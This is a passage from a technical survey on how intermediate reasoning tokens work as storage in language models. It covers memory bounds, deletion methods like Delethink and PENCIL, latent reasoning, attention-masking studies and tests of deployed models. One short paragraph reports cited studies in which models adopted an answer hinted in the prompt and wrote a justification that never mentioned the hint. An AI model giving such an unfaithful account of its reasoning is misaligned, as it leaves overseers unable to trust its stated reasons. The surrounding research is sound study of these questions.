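On this task, models need both intermediate tokens and the ability to reread the input. The transformer failed when it answered directly, even though it could attend to the whole graph. It succeeded when it wrote out the walk, but on larger graphs this worked well only for models that could also look back at the edges.

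The pattern agrees with the theorem, but the theorem can't explain it. For 64 nodes, the proof requires only 61 bits of memory. Even storing the entire graph takes only 756 bits, since each of the 63 edges connects two of the 64 nodes and so needs 12 bits. That would fit into 48 numbers of 16 bits, and even the smallest Mamba model should have far more memory than that. Mamba probably failed because it's hard to learn to store dozens of edges in a shared memory and retrieve the right one. Deployed transformers similarly failed at majority, although the theoretical requirement was only a few bits.

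A second experiment used pretrained models and ordinary text. Wen and colleagues compared Phi-1.5, an open transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, to a Mamba model and a hybrid with four attention layers, both trained to imitate Phi-1.5. The questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset built on Wikipedia, and each required information from two paragraphs. The researchers put two to eight paragraphs before the question and let the models reason in writing. They used 350 questions, all of which the three models answered correctly when they saw just the two relevant paragraphs.

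When the relevant paragraphs were placed at random, all three models got worse as paragraphs were added. The recurrent model declined fastest, and the hybrid did much better than it. When the relevant paragraphs always came last, accuracy stayed about the same for all three even though the text was just as long, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. The recurrent model had trouble retaining facts it had read some time before the question appeared, and writing out its reasoning didn't make up for this.

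### Notes taken while reading

In the experiments so far, the recurrent models read the whole input before they wrote anything. Zubić and colleagues show that this timing matters for state-space models. Their task is function composition. The input comes in the most convenient order, with a starting number followed by the table of the first function, the table of the second, and so on. Suppose the starting number is 3 and the tables are 2 4 1 3 and 4 3 2 1. The third entry of the first table is 1, and the first entry of the second table is 4, so the answer is 4.

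A reader can solve this in one pass by remembering the current number and keeping track of their place. With tables of 1,000 entries, storing the number takes only 10 bits. But a state-space model with L layers needs much more memory to compose L + 3 functions. If each layer's memory is a vector of d numbers with p bits each, d²p must grow at least in proportion to N/L³, where N is the number of entries in each table.

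The limit comes from how these models update their memory. At every token, a layer multiplies its memory by a matrix and adds a vector. The matrix and vector can depend on the token but not on the memory's contents. But when the model reads the second table, the entry it should keep depends on the number it found in the first. An additional layer can use that number because it receives the output of the layer below. Zubić and colleagues show that K + 1 layers are enough for K functions, with each layer storing a single number of about log N bits.

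If the model writes all its intermediate tokens after the input, the lower bound still holds, because more computation on the final memory can't recover information that the layers failed to combine. If it can instead write a token after each input token, one layer with about log N bits of memory is enough for any number of functions. Each written token becomes part of the input, so the content of the memory can influence the next update. Similarly, Lanchantin and colleagues found that GPT-2 tracked variables much better when it wrote notes between the statements of a program.

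Zubić and colleagues prove that a state-space model with such interleaved notes can do exactly what a one-pass algorithm with the same amount of memory can. The notes are therefore powerful for function composition, where the reader always knows what to look for, but they don't help with index when the query comes last, since every one-pass algorithm needs about n bits of memory for that. The positive results use an idealised model, which Mamba may not be able to imitate, and don't cover training.

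The storage argument depends on the model being able to reread the input after working something out. A recurrent model that writes notes between parts of the input never rereads, but it can use each result before it reads the next part. For a task that can be solved in reading order, this works as well as rereading. But ordinary word problems often put the question after all the quantities, so it is hard to know which quantities to keep while reading them.

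### Keeping the question and only the latest notes

Delethink, a method by Aghajohari and colleagues, also lets the model reread the question but deletes most of what it has written. The model first writes a chunk of 8,000 tokens. The system then deletes everything except the question, the last 4,000 tokens, and about a hundred tokens from the start of the reasoning, which may contain a plan. Each later chunk adds up to 4,000 tokens, and the system repeats the deletion between chunks. With five chunks, the model can write 24,000 tokens in total.

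At each cut, the system also clears the cache and re-encodes the remaining text, because the old keys and values of the last 4,000 tokens would still contain information from the deleted text before them. Only information written in the remaining text survives the cut.

The researchers trained R1-Distill 1.5B, a small open reasoning model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to about 40,000 competition problems. They trained another copy the same way, but with an ordinary chain of thought of up to 24,000 tokens.

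On three sets of problems from the mathematics competitions AIME and HMMT, the Delethink model, which deletes its earlier notes, did at least as well as a model that kept all of its notes. A model limited to 8,000 tokens of reasoning in total scored 5.5 points lower than the Delethink model, so the longer reasoning was useful even though the model could never see most of it at once. When allowed to reason for longer than in training, the Delethink model kept improving up to 128,000 tokens, while the model that kept its notes levelled off. Another Delethink model, trained to write up to 96,000 tokens, solved 49% of the AIME 2024 problems with solutions that averaged 36,000 tokens.

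Deleting notes also reduces the computation needed for training, because attention no longer runs over a growing text. For solutions averaging about 95,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training would take 27 months on a single H100 chip with ordinary reasoning and 7 months with Delethink.

Smaller windows lowered accuracy. The drop was slight with 4,000-token chunks and 2,000 tokens carried over, and clear with 2,000-token chunks and 1,000 tokens carried over, though training still improved the model.

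So for competition mathematics, a model needs only a recent stretch of notes containing the results it is still using, not its full history. At the earlier estimate of 17 bits per token, 4,000 tokens hold at most about 70,000 bits, which is close to the raw size of a single hidden vector in Llama-3-8B. As text, though, the same information is spread over 4,000 positions that every layer can search. This supports the view that a direct answer is limited by how much information is in usable form rather than by how many bits a vector could hold.

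The experiment doesn't test whether the model needs to reread the question, because the question was always in its context. The trimmed model may also have an advantage unrelated to storage. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that models may reason better in short contexts, since most of their early training uses short texts.

Larger models could work this way without being trained to. With 16,000-token chunks, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model nearly matched their ordinary performance. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-OSS solved 161 with deletion and 159 without it, and the Qwen3 model solved 138 either way.

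Aghajohari and colleagues chose crosswords as a harder test, since a solver has to keep all the words it has already found. The two models did about as well as usual on 7 × 7 grids but worse on 14 × 14 grids. The researchers attribute this to the state of the puzzle, which can be larger than the text carried over. But a 14 × 14 grid has only 196 squares, and a compact copy would fit easily into a few thousand tokens. More likely, the models didn't copy the grid forward because they hadn't been trained for a setting in which their notes are deleted.

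### Erasing finished work

Delethink removes the oldest notes whether or not they are still useful. In *PENCIL*, Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025) train a model to mark which notes can be deleted. The model writes an opening marker when it starts a subproblem. When it finishes, it writes a separator, the result and a closing marker. The system then deletes the working, the separator and both markers, so the result directly follows the text that came before the subproblem. Subproblems can be nested, like function calls in a computer program.

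For 29 + 57, the model could open a subproblem to add the units, write out "9 + 7 = 16, so write 6 and carry 1", and return "units 6 carry 1". The longer line would then disappear from the context, and the model would add the tens using the question and the short result.

Yang and colleagues tested this on problems that require a lot of trial and error. In satisfiability, the model decides whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. In the quantified version, the formula must hold for all values of some variables. Einstein's puzzle gives clues about a row of houses and asks who owns the fish. The table shows the longest text the model has to hold at once, with and without erasing.

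| Problem | Everything kept | Finished work erased |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability, 10 variables | 13,804 tokens | 2,507 tokens |
| Quantified formulas, 10 variables | 151,661 tokens | 649 tokens |
| Einstein's puzzle, 5 houses | 151,192 tokens | 3,335 tokens |

Small transformers with a window of 2,048 tokens learned to solve satisfiability problems, using about 11 million parameters, and Einstein's puzzle, using about 25 million. On satisfiability with ten variables, the model that erased its work got 100% right, compared with 50% for an ordinary chain of thought and 51% for direct answers, about the same as guessing. On the full Einstein's puzzle, erasing raised accuracy from 25% to 97%. With only three houses, both methods reached 99%.

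The large differences come mostly from the 2,048-token window. The full reasoning for a hard puzzle is many times longer than that, and the researchers cut off whatever didn't fit. The ordinary models therefore lost information they needed, whereas PENCIL lost only what it had marked as finished. In a separate test on small quantified formulas, where both kinds of model had enough room, the one that erased its work still learned with less computation. Shorter texts take less computation to process, and attention has fewer irrelevant notes to search.

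Yang and colleagues also prove that a transformer with this kind of erasing can simulate any Turing machine that takes T steps and uses S cells of tape. The transformer generates a number of tokens proportional to T, but the length of the text it holds at any one time is at most proportional to S. An ordinary chain of thought has to hold all T steps. S can be much smaller than T. For example, a search through 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities may need only a few hundred cells.

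The proof depends on when the model summarises. If the machine's current state takes 1,000 tokens to write down, summarising after every step would require 1,000 tokens per step. The model instead waits until its text is about twice as long as the state, so it writes a 1,000-token summary only after about 1,000 steps. It then writes about two tokens per step on average, and the text never gets much longer than two or three times the length of the state.

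A model that erases finished subproblems has to solve them again if they come up later. Sung, Hartmann and Zhou (2026), in *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory*, mention the Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. A model that computes the twentieth by recursion, and forgets every finished subproblem, makes 21,891 separate calls. If it could look up earlier results, it would need to compute only 21 different values. Working upwards from the smallest numbers also avoids the repetition and needs only the last two results, so how much work forgetting adds depends on the procedure.

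Sung and colleagues add an external memory to PENCIL, where the model can store a result under an index and read it back later. Their main test is the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. With only a few items, using the memory made solutions slightly longer. From about seven items on, the version without memory needed more tokens, and its solutions grew exponentially. Models with the memory were also more accurate on the larger problems. In a shortest-path problem whose procedure never repeats a calculation, the memory roughly doubled the number of tokens.

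A model that can erase its notes can, in principle, solve the same problems without rereading old ones, but rereading can reduce the work from exponential to polynomial. Most word problems have too few steps for this to matter.

### When a short note can replace a long text

The index problem requires the model to keep the whole list because any part of it might matter later. In other tasks, a very short note can hold everything from the earlier text that affects what comes next. Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits*, prove how much storage such notes can save for artificial languages with a tree structure.

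In one of these languages, each node of a tree gets a random colour different from its parent's. The text lists only the colours of the leaves, from left to right. The colours of the inner nodes shape the text without appearing in it, much as a chapter's topic shapes sentences that don't mention it. A model trained on such texts has to generate new ones that fit some valid colouring of the whole tree.

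A model that writes only the leaves and has a context limited to recent text almost always fails if the tree has enough branches per node for the number of colours. Each short passage may be fine, but the passages don't fit together. Gaitonde and colleagues compare this to code in which every function compiles but the program doesn't. Without notes, the model can get the global structure right only if its context grows in proportion to the full length n.

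A model can generate the language exactly with about log n bits of working memory that it can read and change as it writes. The memory holds the hidden colours on the path from the root to the current leaf and the model's place in the tree. One experiment used three colours and a tree with six levels below the root and four children per inner node. Each text had 4,096 leaves, but the path and place together take only about 22 bits. Transformers trained to write such notes matched the true language with windows far smaller than the text, while those without notes failed roughly as the theory predicts.

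The hidden colours aren't in the text, so a model without notes has to reread a large number of leaves to infer them each time. A model with notes writes down each hidden colour when it chooses it, and can later read the colour directly. Worked solutions often similarly state an intermediate quantity that the problem only implies. However, the model generates this language itself and has no separate question to answer. The theorem is about how much of its own past a model needs to see, and it doesn't show that a short note could replace the question in a word problem.

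### Vectors in place of written steps

Latent reasoning methods keep the question and the extra positions but use hidden vectors in place of written words. In Coconut, a method from 2025, the model feeds the hidden vector from its last position back in as the next input, without choosing a token. Each vector depends on the one before it, so every step still adds a pass through the layers. A vector can carry more information than a single token, but the intermediate steps are no longer readable text.

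Aichberger and Hochreiter (2026), in *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning*, remove the extra passes too. Their method, Reasoning in Memory, puts blocks of special tokens after the question. Each block has two memory tokens between an opening and a closing marker. The series of blocks is the same for every problem, so the model can process all of them in one pass. But the tokens' hidden vectors differ, because each position can attend to the question and to the earlier blocks.

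The blocks are useless at first, and the model learns to use them in two stages. In the first, the model predicts the next step of a written solution from the blocks so far. It can't see the earlier written steps, so it has to work out their results in the blocks' vectors. The second stage drops the written steps, and the model predicts the final answer after every block.

Aichberger and Hochreiter trained GPT-2 and Llama-3.2 models on an enlarged version of GSM8K and tested them on GSM8K and a harder variant. Their method matched or exceeded earlier latent methods, including ones that generate their vectors one at a time.

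This comparison is unusually favourable to the storage argument because the blocks give the model more positions that can read the question and more vectors that can hold partial results, but no more layers to run in sequence. If the blocks help, serial depth can't be the reason. However, the model was also trained to predict every step of the solution, which gave it many more training signals than a model trained only on final answers. Separating the two effects would require comparing it with a model that had the same training but answered without blocks.

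The method also can't replace a chain of thought on every task. The theorem by He and colleagues about filler tokens applies to any fixed tokens, however well trained, so the blocks can't track arbitrarily long series of rearrangements if TC0 and NC1 differ. GSM8K problems are short enough that a model might fit all their steps into the layers of a single pass.

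## What attention does during step-by-step reasoning

Comparing architectures shows which abilities a task requires, but not whether trained transformers use them as the storage argument describes. To test this, researchers record which positions a model attends to as it generates text, then block or alter some of that attention and see whether the output changes.

### A circuit that fetches one item per step

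Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, did this with transformers of only two layers. Their tasks update a running state once for each input item:

s_t = F(s_(t−1), x_t).

For parity, the items are bits, the state starts at 0, and F flips the state whenever the next bit is 1. The model reads the bits and an end-of-input marker, then writes each state in turn.

To write state t, the model needs the previous state and item t. The previous state is the token it has just written, so it's already in the hidden vector at the current position. Item t is further back, and Cabannes and colleagues worked out how two layers with one head each could find it:

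1. The head in the first layer attends to the end marker and retrieves its position.
2. The first feed-forward network subtracts that position from the current one and adds 1, which gives t.
3. The head in the second layer attends to position t and retrieves the item there.
4. The second feed-forward network computes F from the item and the previous state.

This circuit is called an iteration head. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the end marker is at position 5, and the circuit does the following.

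| Current position | Position to search for | Item found | Previous state | State written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 − 5 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 − 5 + 1 = 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last state is 1, so the number of ones is odd.

The researchers then trained models with this architecture and hidden vectors of 128 numbers on about 16,000 sequences of 1 to 32 items. The trained models' attention matched the design. On an input of 29 bits, the first-layer head attended to the end marker at every step, and the second-layer head moved along the input one bit at a time. When the researchers forced the heads to attend only to these positions, accuracy stayed perfect. When they blocked either head from attending to its target, accuracy fell almost to chance.

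So each token the model writes does let it reread the question. But the attention pattern hardly changed with the values of the bits, because the position to search for depends on how many states the model has written, not on what they are. We therefore can't tell from parity whether models use a result to decide where to look next, which is also part of the storage argument. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes iteration heads as attending to the model's own earlier tokens. But in the circuit that Cabannes and colleagues found, the head fetches an item from the question and doesn't need to fetch the previous result.

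On a task that multiplies the state by the next item, adds 1 and takes the remainder after division by 11, two-layer models that wrote out the states clearly outperformed both two-layer models that answered directly and one-layer models that wrote out the states. On parity, models that answered directly did better than those that wrote out the states when vectors had only 32 numbers and inputs had up to 32 bits. A model can answer directly by averaging all the bits and working out whether the total is odd, which apparently takes less capacity than subtracting positions. A one-layer model also learned to write correct parity states, so it must have used some other circuit. When vectors were short, the first layer sometimes stored each bit together with the one before it, so the second-layer head had to attend to only every other position.

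In this design, the attention heads do the same work whatever F is. To test this, Cabannes and colleagues trained a model to copy its input, then retrained only its last feed-forward network on parity. It reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the data. They also trained whole models on the multiplication task for 200 passes before switching to parity. These models learned parity in under 300 passes in total, compared with about 1,000 for models trained on parity alone. Models seem able to learn to fetch the next item on one task and reuse that ability on others.

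### Hiding every note except the last

An iteration head needs no state older than the last one. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) use an attention mask to block access to older states. Their "inductive scratchpad" separates states with a marker, and the model can attend only to the question and the previous state while writing a new one. They also renumber the positions so that every step is numbered as if it were the first after the question.

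One of their tasks gives the edges of a directed graph and asks whether a path leads from one node to another. Suppose the edges are a→x, n→y, q→a, t→n, y→t and x→q, and the question is whether a leads to t. The model writes the nodes it visits as a, x, q, a. It has returned to a without reaching t, so the answer is no. At each step it has to find the edge that starts at the node it just wrote so, unlike in parity, what it searches for depends on the last result.

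Abbe and colleagues trained models on 6-step walks in graphs of 24 nodes, then tested them on 12-step walks in graphs of the same size. With an ordinary scratchpad, which leaves all earlier states visible, the model was perfect on 6 steps and failed on 12. With the inductive scratchpad, it could also do the 12-step walks. The method extended to longer inputs too.

| Task | Longest input in training | Longest input solved |
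|---|---|---|
| Parity | 30 bits | 50 to 55 bits, depending on the run |
| Addition, with random spaces between digits | 10 digits | 18 digits |
| Addition, with the numbers shifted at each step | 4 digits | 26 digits |

The mask hides everything else, so these results show that the question and the latest state are enough for such tasks. Hiding the older states may not have caused the improvement, though, because transformers often fail at positions they never saw in training, and renumbering avoids those positions. The inputs also need some preparation, such as random spaces between the digits or random text before each number.

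### Changing a written value

If a model uses its intermediate tokens as storage, changing one of them should change what follows. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, tested this with the open model Qwen-2.5-1.5B. They trained it to write out long multiplication and to find the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. They generated up to 100,000 examples for each problem size and used 90% for training. The model was nearly perfect when it wrote out the steps, but when it answered directly, it began to struggle at three-digit by three-digit multiplication and failed completely on larger numbers.

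Removing the words from the multiplication steps and leaving only numbers and symbols did no harm. The researchers then replaced a single number in the working, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. When they changed a written carry from 2 to 4 in the multiplication of 8493 by 7, the model gave 59471, the answer implied by the altered working, instead of 59451. The model had used the written carry rather than recomputing it from the question.

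Such changes took effect less often in multiplication than in the grid problem, mostly because the model took shortcuts when one factor was 0 or 1. While the model was multiplying 7967 by 1000, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9. The next digit changed as expected, but the model still wrote 7967000 as the result of the line. It had apparently copied the original number instead of using the digits it had just worked out.

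In a further experiment with 5 × 5 grids, Zhu and colleagues had the model write only 9 of the 25 intermediate sums, each as a single vector, so it sometimes had to do three comparisons and additions between one written value and the next. It got most one-digit and two-digit sums right, but almost none of the larger ones. The vectors had enough room to store these numbers, so the model probably couldn't do that much arithmetic in one pass. In both versions of the task, the researchers could decode the next value from the hidden vectors only at about layer 20 and later.

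Zhu and colleagues trained the model on exactly these steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about how general-purpose models use reasoning steps they generate on their own.

### Counting records in a long text

In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence of rereading in large models. They scattered up to 20 short records through passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked models to count them. They compared direct answers with reasoning in twelve groups of models, most of which can answer either way with the same weights. For passages of 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy of direct answers was 100% with 3 records, 30% with 10 and 0% with 20. Averaged over all lengths and counts, reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

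In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, they also looked at where the attention went. When the model answers directly, certain heads at the last position spread their attention over all the records at once. To measure the spread, take the share p_j of a head's attention to the records that goes to record j, and compute

effective number of records = exp(−Σ p_j log p_j).

This equals N if the head divides its attention evenly among N records, and 1 if it attends to only one record. The heads covered about 80% of the records on average. When the models reasoned, they listed the records one at a time, and just before they wrote each one, certain heads attended mainly to that record. This resembles what the second-layer head does in an iteration head.

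The researchers then tried to read the running count from Qwen3-8B's hidden vectors, using texts with ten records. They identified the right count 46% of the time from vectors taken at the records, which are what the model has when it answers directly, and 98% of the time from vectors taken at the items in the model's own list. The count takes only four bits, so its size can't be the problem. The vectors for neighbouring counts overlap, and they become harder to tell apart as the count rises. This supports the idea that the limit is on usable information. Counting needs little serial depth, so depth is a less likely explanation, although a model that had never learned to count precisely might produce much the same results.

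Removing heads confirmed that the spread-out attention matters for direct answers. Removing the selected heads at the answer position changed the count by 54.5% in Qwen3-8B and 24.7% in Gemma-4-E4B, while removing random heads from the same layers changed it by 4.0% and 6.0%. Interventions on the reasoning models suggest that they keep an internal count as they list the records, even if they don't number the items. Without numbering, the count isn't in the text, and later positions probably get it from the cache.

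A model that lists the records can still miss some, because each search can fail. If every search fails independently with probability γ, the chance of finding all N records is (1 − γ)^N. With γ at 2%, a model would find all 20 records only 67% of the time. Longer texts make each search harder. With five records in 1,000 tokens, reasoning raised Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy from 37% to 100%, but with five records in 20,000 tokens, it raised accuracy only from 33% to 43%.

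### Why attention weights aren't enough

A high attention weight shows that a position received something from an earlier token, but the model's output may not depend on it. The value it received may be close to zero, later layers may not use it, or another head may supply the same information.

A low attention weight on a token does not prove that the model ignores its information, because that information can take an indirect route. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) blocked all attention from the answer position to the question in a model that answers questions about images. Accuracy fell only from 58.8% to 53.2%. Information about the question could still reach the answer position through the hidden vectors of the tokens in between, which had attended to the question freely. The experiment therefore measures how much direct attention adds, not how much the model depends on the question.

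Other interventions mask whole attention heads. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) estimates that about 5% of attention heads are retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text. Masking them in Mistral-7B made its written reasoning much less accurate on tests that included GSM8K, but hardly affected its direct answers. The paper describes the masked model as "blind" to important information in the question. *DeCoRe* (2024) found a similar effect in Llama-3-8B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. When the prompt included those paragraphs, masking 20 retrieval heads made step-by-step answers worse than ordinary direct answers.

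The storage argument predicts this result, since writing steps should help only if the model can look things up as it goes. But the direct answers may have held up for other reasons. The model may have relied on facts stored in its weights, as the 2024 paper on retrieval heads suggests. A model of that size also gets few GSM8K problems right when it answers directly, so its score couldn't fall far. Retrieval heads also read the model's own reasoning steps. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) reports that models without these heads lose track of their reasoning and contradict it. Masking the heads therefore can't separate the effect of rereading the question from the effect of rereading the reasoning steps.

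### Which sentences later steps depend on

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compares attention with two measures of actual influence. The study used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 48 layers, and 20 solutions to ten difficult problems from the MATH dataset. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

Researchers measured a sentence's influence on the answer by comparing 100 continuations that kept the sentence with 100 that restarted where it began. From the second set, they counted only those in which the model wrote something different in its place. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, such as "Wait, I made a mistake", changed the final answer more than calculations did. When the researchers instead stopped the model at a given sentence and made it answer at once, calculations seemed to matter most. These results are compatible because a plan largely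 determines which calculations follow, but the model can't give the answer until it has done them.

They also identified "receiver heads", which concentrate on a few earlier sentences. These heads attended most to plans, doubts and checks, and little to calculations. But the attention a sentence received from them correlated only weakly, at 0.22, with its influence on later sentences. Removing 512 of the model's 1,920 heads lowered accuracy from 64% to 28% when they were receiver heads, and to 37% when they were other heads from the same layers. Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference.

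As a more direct test, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all later attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first gets 20 and proposes a check in sentence 12. It then converts the number to decimal and gets 19, points out the conflict in sentences 43 and 44, and explains in sentence 66 that leading zeros don't count. Blocking attention to sentence 12 had an especially strong effect on sentences 43 and 66, so the model was still using sentence 12 more than 50 sentences later. The measure agreed only loosely with the resampling results, with a correlation of 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues warn that blocking attention gives the model inputs unlike any in its training. They studied only links between sentences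 in the written reasoning, so their results don't show how often the model went back to the question.

### Reading from the question and the notes at once

In *How to think step-by-step* (2024), Dutta, Singh and colleagues traced where a model gets each word of its reasoning. They gave Llama-2 7B, an open model from 2023, logic problems about invented creatures, so it couldn't rely on facts from training. For example, given that tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, the model has to work out whether Max is bright. It first repeats that Max is a lempus and that lempuses are tumpuses, and concludes that Max is a tumpus. It then repeats that tumpuses are bright and concludes that Max is bright.

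The researchers split this output into ten small decisions. For each one, they found the attention heads that contribute the right word and traced the information back through earlier layers to its source.

| Part of the solution | Where heads collect the word |
|---|---|
| Choosing and copying the first two premises | the question |
| Concluding that Max is a tumpus | the question and the written steps |
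| Choosing and copying the last premise | mainly the question |
| Concluding that Max is bright | the question and the written steps |

The model therefore rereads the question for each new premise and uses the steps it has already written when it draws a conclusion, which is broadly consistent with the storage argument. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) shows that when Qwen3-8B copies a phrase, a head's attention moves along the original token by token. Dutta and colleagues also found heads that take the right word from the worked examples in the prompt, where it has a different role. These heads became rarer as the solution went on. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) includes attention maps in which written tokens likewise attend strongly to the question and only weakly to the examples.

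All the attention heads that contribute the right word are in the second half of Llama-2's 32 layers, while the first half mostly moves information between related words. Dutta and colleagues call this division a "functional rift". Pan and colleagues use the same term for a model that tries to solve the problem directly from the question while also following the written steps. Dutta and colleagues found parallel routes to each next word, which is weaker evidence for such a hidden solution. If the word "tumpus" is in both the question and the written steps, a head that fetches it from the question may just be rereading it.

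### Shortcuts past the written steps

There is better evidence that models sometimes don't use the steps they write. Zhu and colleagues' model ignored an altered digit when it could copy a number instead. Pan and colleagues cite studies in which models reached the right answer despite a mistake in their written steps. In other studies they cite, models adopted an answer hinted at in the prompt and justified it without mentioning the hint. In such cases, the written steps may have contributed little to the answer.

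Models can't use a shortcut on hard problems, because they can't get the answer without the steps. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) removed the reasoning from two large models' solutions to AIME 2025 math competition problems. When the models had to complete a phrase such as "Thus, the answer is", both scored 0%. When they could continue freely, OLMo-3.1-32B scored 28% and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 46%, because they worked the problems out again in the space meant for the answer. Experiments that remove or damage a chain of thought can therefore understate its importance if the model is free to write a new one.

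### When rereading fades

A model doesn't need to keep rereading the question once its intermediate reasoning contains everything relevant. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) measured attention in models that reason about graphs using hidden vectors instead of words. When the models answered, about half of the attention in the first layer went to the last of these vectors. The edges listed in the question got 2.3%, and 0.5% in a version trained with the Coconut method.

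In vision-language models, which take images as well as text, attention to the image shows a similar decline, which may do some harm. The model converts an image into tokens at the start of the input and can attend to them at any later point. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) found on four benchmarks that attention to the image peaks within the first few tens of written tokens and then falls steadily, while attention to the written text keeps rising. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) found a steeper decline on mathematical problems than on a task of spotting differences between images.

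Part of the decline occurs because attention weights sum to one and the image stays the same size while the text grows, as *Look on Demand* (2026) points out. If an image takes up 500 tokens and every token gets equal weight, the image gets half of the attention when there are 500 tokens of text and a tenth when there are 4,500. But attention within the image also becomes less focused, which the growing text alone can't explain. In *v1* (2025), a model had to locate an object in a picture. At first, its middle and late layers gave extra attention to the region with the object. By the middle of the response, that region was getting only about 0.8 times as much attention per token as the image as a whole.

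It is less clear whether this reduces accuracy. *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025) found that attention to the image had dropped sharply after about 20% of the response. Removing the image partway through the reasoning lowered accuracy by only 2.2%. The paper concludes that the model relies too much on its own text. But the model may have written down most of what it needed by then, in which case relying on that text would be reasonable.

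*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) tried two ways to return the model's attention to the image. At four points in the reasoning, it inserted either the image again or a sentence such as "I need to see the image". The first gives the model a new copy of the image, while the second only prompts it to reread the copy it already has. Both immediately raised attention to the image. Inserting the image helped more, with accuracy about 1.5% higher than with ordinary reasoning, so the written reasoning had probably left out something useful. *ReGround* (2026) adds that a second look helps only if the model has correctly identified its mistake.

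A model can copy "14 boxes of 6 pencils" from a word problem into its reasoning without losing anything, but a description of a diagram leaves out most of the detail. *More Thought, Less Seeing?* (2025) also found that when a model's reasoning was artificially lengthened, its attention to the image fell further while its attention to the instruction text increased.

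## Tests of deployed models: longer inputs, repeated questions and filler tokens

Most leading language models run only on their makers' servers, where outside researchers can't trace or block attention. Researchers can still change the prompt and control how much a model writes before it answers. If one position can gather only a limited amount of information, direct answers should get worse as they depend on more of the input, and written steps should help. Researchers can also add a second copy of the question, or filler tokens such as a row of dots, before the answer. Both give the model more positions from which to read the input, without giving it any written intermediate results.

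### Lists of up to 200 items

In 2025, Schnabel and colleagues tested larger and smaller versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 on inputs of about 6, 50, 100 and 200 items. At 200 items, none of the six models did better than guessing on majority, triplet matching or graph reachability. Most stayed accurate at every length on index lookup, equality and pair matching.

Asking the models to think step by step in under 250 words helped modestly, mainly on shorter inputs. Two reasoning models without this limit, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, did far better on the hard problems, especially o3. They often used thousands of tokens, and sometimes more than 10,000.

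The researchers found a similar pattern in more ordinary material. Given a set of hotel reviews, models were much better at finding the one negative review, a form of index lookup, than at deciding whether most reviews were positive. The models also had trouble with short programs that copy a value from variable to variable, a form of reachability.

Models also did poorly at deciding whether two sets share an element when each set is a string of bits, a problem that is easy for a BAPO. Schnabel and colleagues attribute this to how models represent positions, not to bandwidth. So low accuracy on a long list can have causes other than limited bandwidth.

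### GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2026, Tomlinson and colleagues tested newer models on the three hard problems. They used six problem sizes from 5 to 101, with 250 instances where the answer was yes and 250 where it was no. They could switch off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning, but could only limit Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 128 tokens.

| | Reasoning off or at the minimum | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | falls quickly to guessing on all three problems | nearly perfect at every reasoning level, with tokens growing roughly in proportion to size |
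| Gemini 2.5 Pro | falls quickly to guessing on all three problems | much better, but only about 75% on the larger majority problems, and 8,000 to 9,000 tokens for majority and triplets at size 101 |

On two easy problems, finding the largest number in a list and comparing two bit strings, GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect without reasoning. With reasoning on, its token use leveled off as the inputs grew. For finding the rightmost even number, token use rose with length but stayed far below the level for the hard problems.

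The growth in token use on the hard problems agrees with the proof that a constant-bandwidth BAPO needs tokens in proportion to the input's length. But any procedure that goes through a list item by item uses tokens in proportion to the list's length, even if limited bandwidth doesn't require it. The failures without reasoning are more informative, though the three problems don't test the same thing.

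Majority requires an exact count because the lists are as evenly split as possible. A list of size 101 has either 50 or 51 ones. A model that estimated the number of ones with a standard error of five would answer correctly only 54% of the time, which is hard to tell from guessing. The models may therefore pass along a rough count that just isn't precise enough. This would fit what Shan and colleagues found inside Qwen3-8B, where the vectors for neighbouring counts overlap.

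Reachability needs serial depth as well as bandwidth. In the 2025 tests, a 200-node graph consisted of two separate paths of 99 edges each, and the model had to decide whether two nodes were on the same path. Triplet matching needs very little depth, because a circuit can check every pair at once. GPT-5.2's failure at triplet matching is therefore the best evidence for limited bandwidth in these experiments, although the model may never have learned how to do the task.

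### Word limits and a refusal to count

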